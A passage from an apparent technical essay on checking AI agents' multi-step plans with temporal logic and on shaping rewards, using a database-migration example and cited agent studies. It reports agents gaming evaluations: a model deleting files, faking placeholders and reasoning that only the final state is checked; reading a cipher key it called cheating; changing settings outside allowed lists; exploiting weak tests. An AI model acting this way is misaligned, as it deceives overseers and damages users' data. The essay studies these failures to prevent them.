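Suppose the decomposition also includes F *v*, the requirement that the application work with the new database. The agent's copying tool converts the data to a newer format, which the application can't read. The new copy is intact, so the check succeeds and the agent deletes the original. The trace is {o}, {o, n}, {o, n, k}, {n}, and *v* can no longer become true.

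The last subgoal fails, so this isn't quite a staged loophole, but a checker that looked at one stage at a time would have approved every earlier stage. An ordinary temporal formula would also reject the run too late. The administrator could prevent this particular mistake with *o* U *v*, which means "keep the old copy until the application works with the new one".

A general rule has to require that success remain possible. Expressing this takes CTL, where the rule is AG EF *v*, meaning that from every reachable state there is still a way to make *v* true. This rule can be used to reject the plan only if the checker's transition model makes the conversion irreversible.

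Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Subgoal at a Time* that agents do better when they don't consider the later stages of a task. Their system, GenZ-LTL, turns a formula into a Büchi automaton and reads the possible next steps from it. Each subgoal has something to reach and a set of things to avoid. For ¬green U blue, the agent must reach blue and avoid green until it does.

GenZ-LTL trains one policy on single subgoals chosen at random. During a task, it estimates which available subgoal offers the best balance of progress and safety, pursues that one, and then checks the automaton again. Guo and colleagues mainly argue that a policy given a whole sequence of subgoals can do badly on sequences longer than those it trained on, and that giving it one subgoal at a time avoids this problem.

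Unlike GenZ-LTL, DeepLTL takes the sequence of subgoals into account. In a simulation where a robot drives between coloured zones, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time on four complex formulas and DeepLTL 87%. On four simpler formulas, the rates were 99% and 91%, but DeepLTL's successful runs averaged 220 steps, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL. Looking ahead apparently helped DeepLTL find efficient routes through familiar sequences.

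GenZ-LTL can also abandon a subgoal. In one test, the robot had to reach either magenta or a place where blue and green overlapped, while avoiding yellow. Blue and green were closer but didn't overlap anywhere. GenZ-LTL tried to reach an overlap for a set time and then switched to magenta, while the other systems got stuck.

These results are good evidence about training, but the zones don't show how much harm a bad early choice can do, because a robot that drives to the wrong place can usually drive back. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing subgoals greedily can miss a way to satisfy the formula. They suggest trying different sequences from the start if the agent can reset its environment. That would work in a simulated migration, but an administrator can't reset a real one after the original is gone.

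GenZ-LTL also takes its subgoals from the automaton for the whole goal. If the robot reaches them while avoiding everything it should, it makes progress towards satisfying the formula. A language model's list has no such connection to the goal, so the experiment doesn't support working through an arbitrary list one item at a time.

### Damage that no subgoal mentions

Suppose the new server is full, and the agent makes room by deleting another team's archive. If *b* means "the archive is intact", the trace is {o, b}, {o}, {o, n}, {o, n, k}, {n}. It satisfies F n, F k and F ¬o, and even the full database goal, which includes no condition on archives. Ruling it out requires another formula, G b.

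Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, report a similar case from a small language model they had trained to work in a terminal. The task was to process a set of financial documents and put the invoice data in a table. The model accidentally deleted the documents, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the table by hand. In its reasoning, it noted that the evaluation probably checked the final state, but the run scored zero.

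A temporal formula could also have caught this, depending on the labels. Let *d* mean that files with the right names exist. F(end ∧ d) accepts the run because the placeholders exist at the end. G d rejects it because the files were missing for at least one step. But G d would accept a run in which a single command replaced each document with a placeholder. A formula could reject that run only if the labelling function compared the files' contents with the originals.

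In another run, the agent had to recover a cipher's key by attacking the cipher, but it read the key from the program's internal data instead. In its reasoning, it called this cheating, then decided that the instructions didn't prohibit it. This run also scored zero. The formula G ¬read_key would have caught the shortcut if someone had thought to include that formula beforehand.

Such prohibitions are hard to list in full. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from AI researchers of unexpected behaviour and describes how systems can exploit unstated constraints. An administrator can reduce the problem by listing what the agent *may* change and forbidding everything else. Incident-Arena did this for each repair, and in 448 failures the agent had changed a setting outside the permitted list. In most of the cases with a detailed record, the setting belonged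 to a different part of the system from the fault. An allowlist would also prevent the deletion of the archive if it named the files the agent may delete rather than permitting the delete command for any file.

### What the remedies fix

The most useful remedy is to check the finished run against the whole goal, regardless of the subgoals. A run that loses the new copy at the end then fails, even if it satisfied F n earlier. But this check detects a choice that blocks a later stage only when it is too late, and it can't detect damage that the goal doesn't cover.

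Final conditions are also often weak in practice. Ivison and colleagues had a language model generate 14,601 command-line tasks for training, each with a program to test the result. A second language model judged 76.4% of these tests too weak, meaning an agent could pass without fully completing the task, and repaired them where it could. Training on the repaired set gave a success rate of 65.6% on one benchmark, compared with 59.8% for the original set. The repairs also removed some leaked answers, so stronger tests may not explain the whole gain.

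Carrying prohibitions through every stage protects against the damage they forbid. GenZ-LTL treats them as hard constraints during training, and this seems to work. On three indefinitely running tasks in the coloured zones, it entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL. The administrator must still decide when each prohibition ends. The formula *o* U *c*, for example, lifts the ban on deleting the original after a successful check.

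Vacuity tests take little computation to run on a recorded trace, because a program only has to evaluate one more formula. Bacchiani recommends choosing a policy that exercises the clause over an equally successful one that doesn't, and adding scenarios that force the trigger to occur. An administrator could deliberately damage a copy in a simulated migration to see whether the agent copies the data again. Without such a scenario, hundreds of successful migrations might include no failed check.

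In training, a designer can also pay for subgoals only if the final result is right. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, use this rule to train a language model that looks up evidence and then judges which of two answers is better. The model earns a reward for the right judgement and an extra amount for choosing suitable tools along the way:

R = R_final + sign(R_final) · λ · R_tools

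Here sign(R_final) is 1 if the final reward is positive and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A model that uses all the right tools but reaches the wrong judgement gets no bonus for using them.

In the database example, a designer could give the agent a reward of 1 for satisfying the whole goal and, only if the agent satisfies it, another 0.1 each for making a copy and checking it. Ignoring discounting, an agent that does all of this gets 1.2. An agent that skips the check gets 1.1 if the data survives and nothing if it loses the data. Potential-based shaping can't create this preference for checking, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

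The designer should reward each subgoal only once. Otherwise an agent could make and remove twenty copies before finishing and collect 0.1 for each, which is a variation on the milestone loop. The rule also depends entirely on the final test. If that test accepts placeholder files, the agent gets the full reward for them, including the extra reward for subgoals.

The main drawback is that an agent learns nothing from attempts that all fail. The learning methods that Hu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues use compare several attempts at the same task, so they need a difference in reward. Ivison and colleagues rewarded only the outcome, and in roughly 40% of their groups of attempts, every attempt scored zero. Extra rewards that depend on success would also have been zero in those groups. Potential-based shaping wouldn't change this if all failed endings have the same potential, because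 its rewards would add up to the same total for every failed attempt at a task, and comparing totals would show no difference. It could help in the 9×9 grid because Q-learning updates its estimates after every step.
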